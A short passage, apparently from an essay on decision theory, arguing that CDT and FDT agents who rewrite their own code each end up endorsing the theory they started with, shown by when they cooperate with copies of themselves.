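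It would be better still if people who started with different theories ended up with the same one. This happens to some extent, since defenders of CDT, EDT and FDT often agree about which program to build. But suppose a CDT agent rewrites its own code today. It has a reason to cooperate with copies made tomorrow, because the change will affect how they behave, but no such reason to cooperate with copies made yesterday, so it will go on defecting against those. An FDT agent will cooperate with exact copies of itself whenever they were made, and will see no reason to stop. In this case, each agent approves the theory it started with, so repeating the test won't bring them together.
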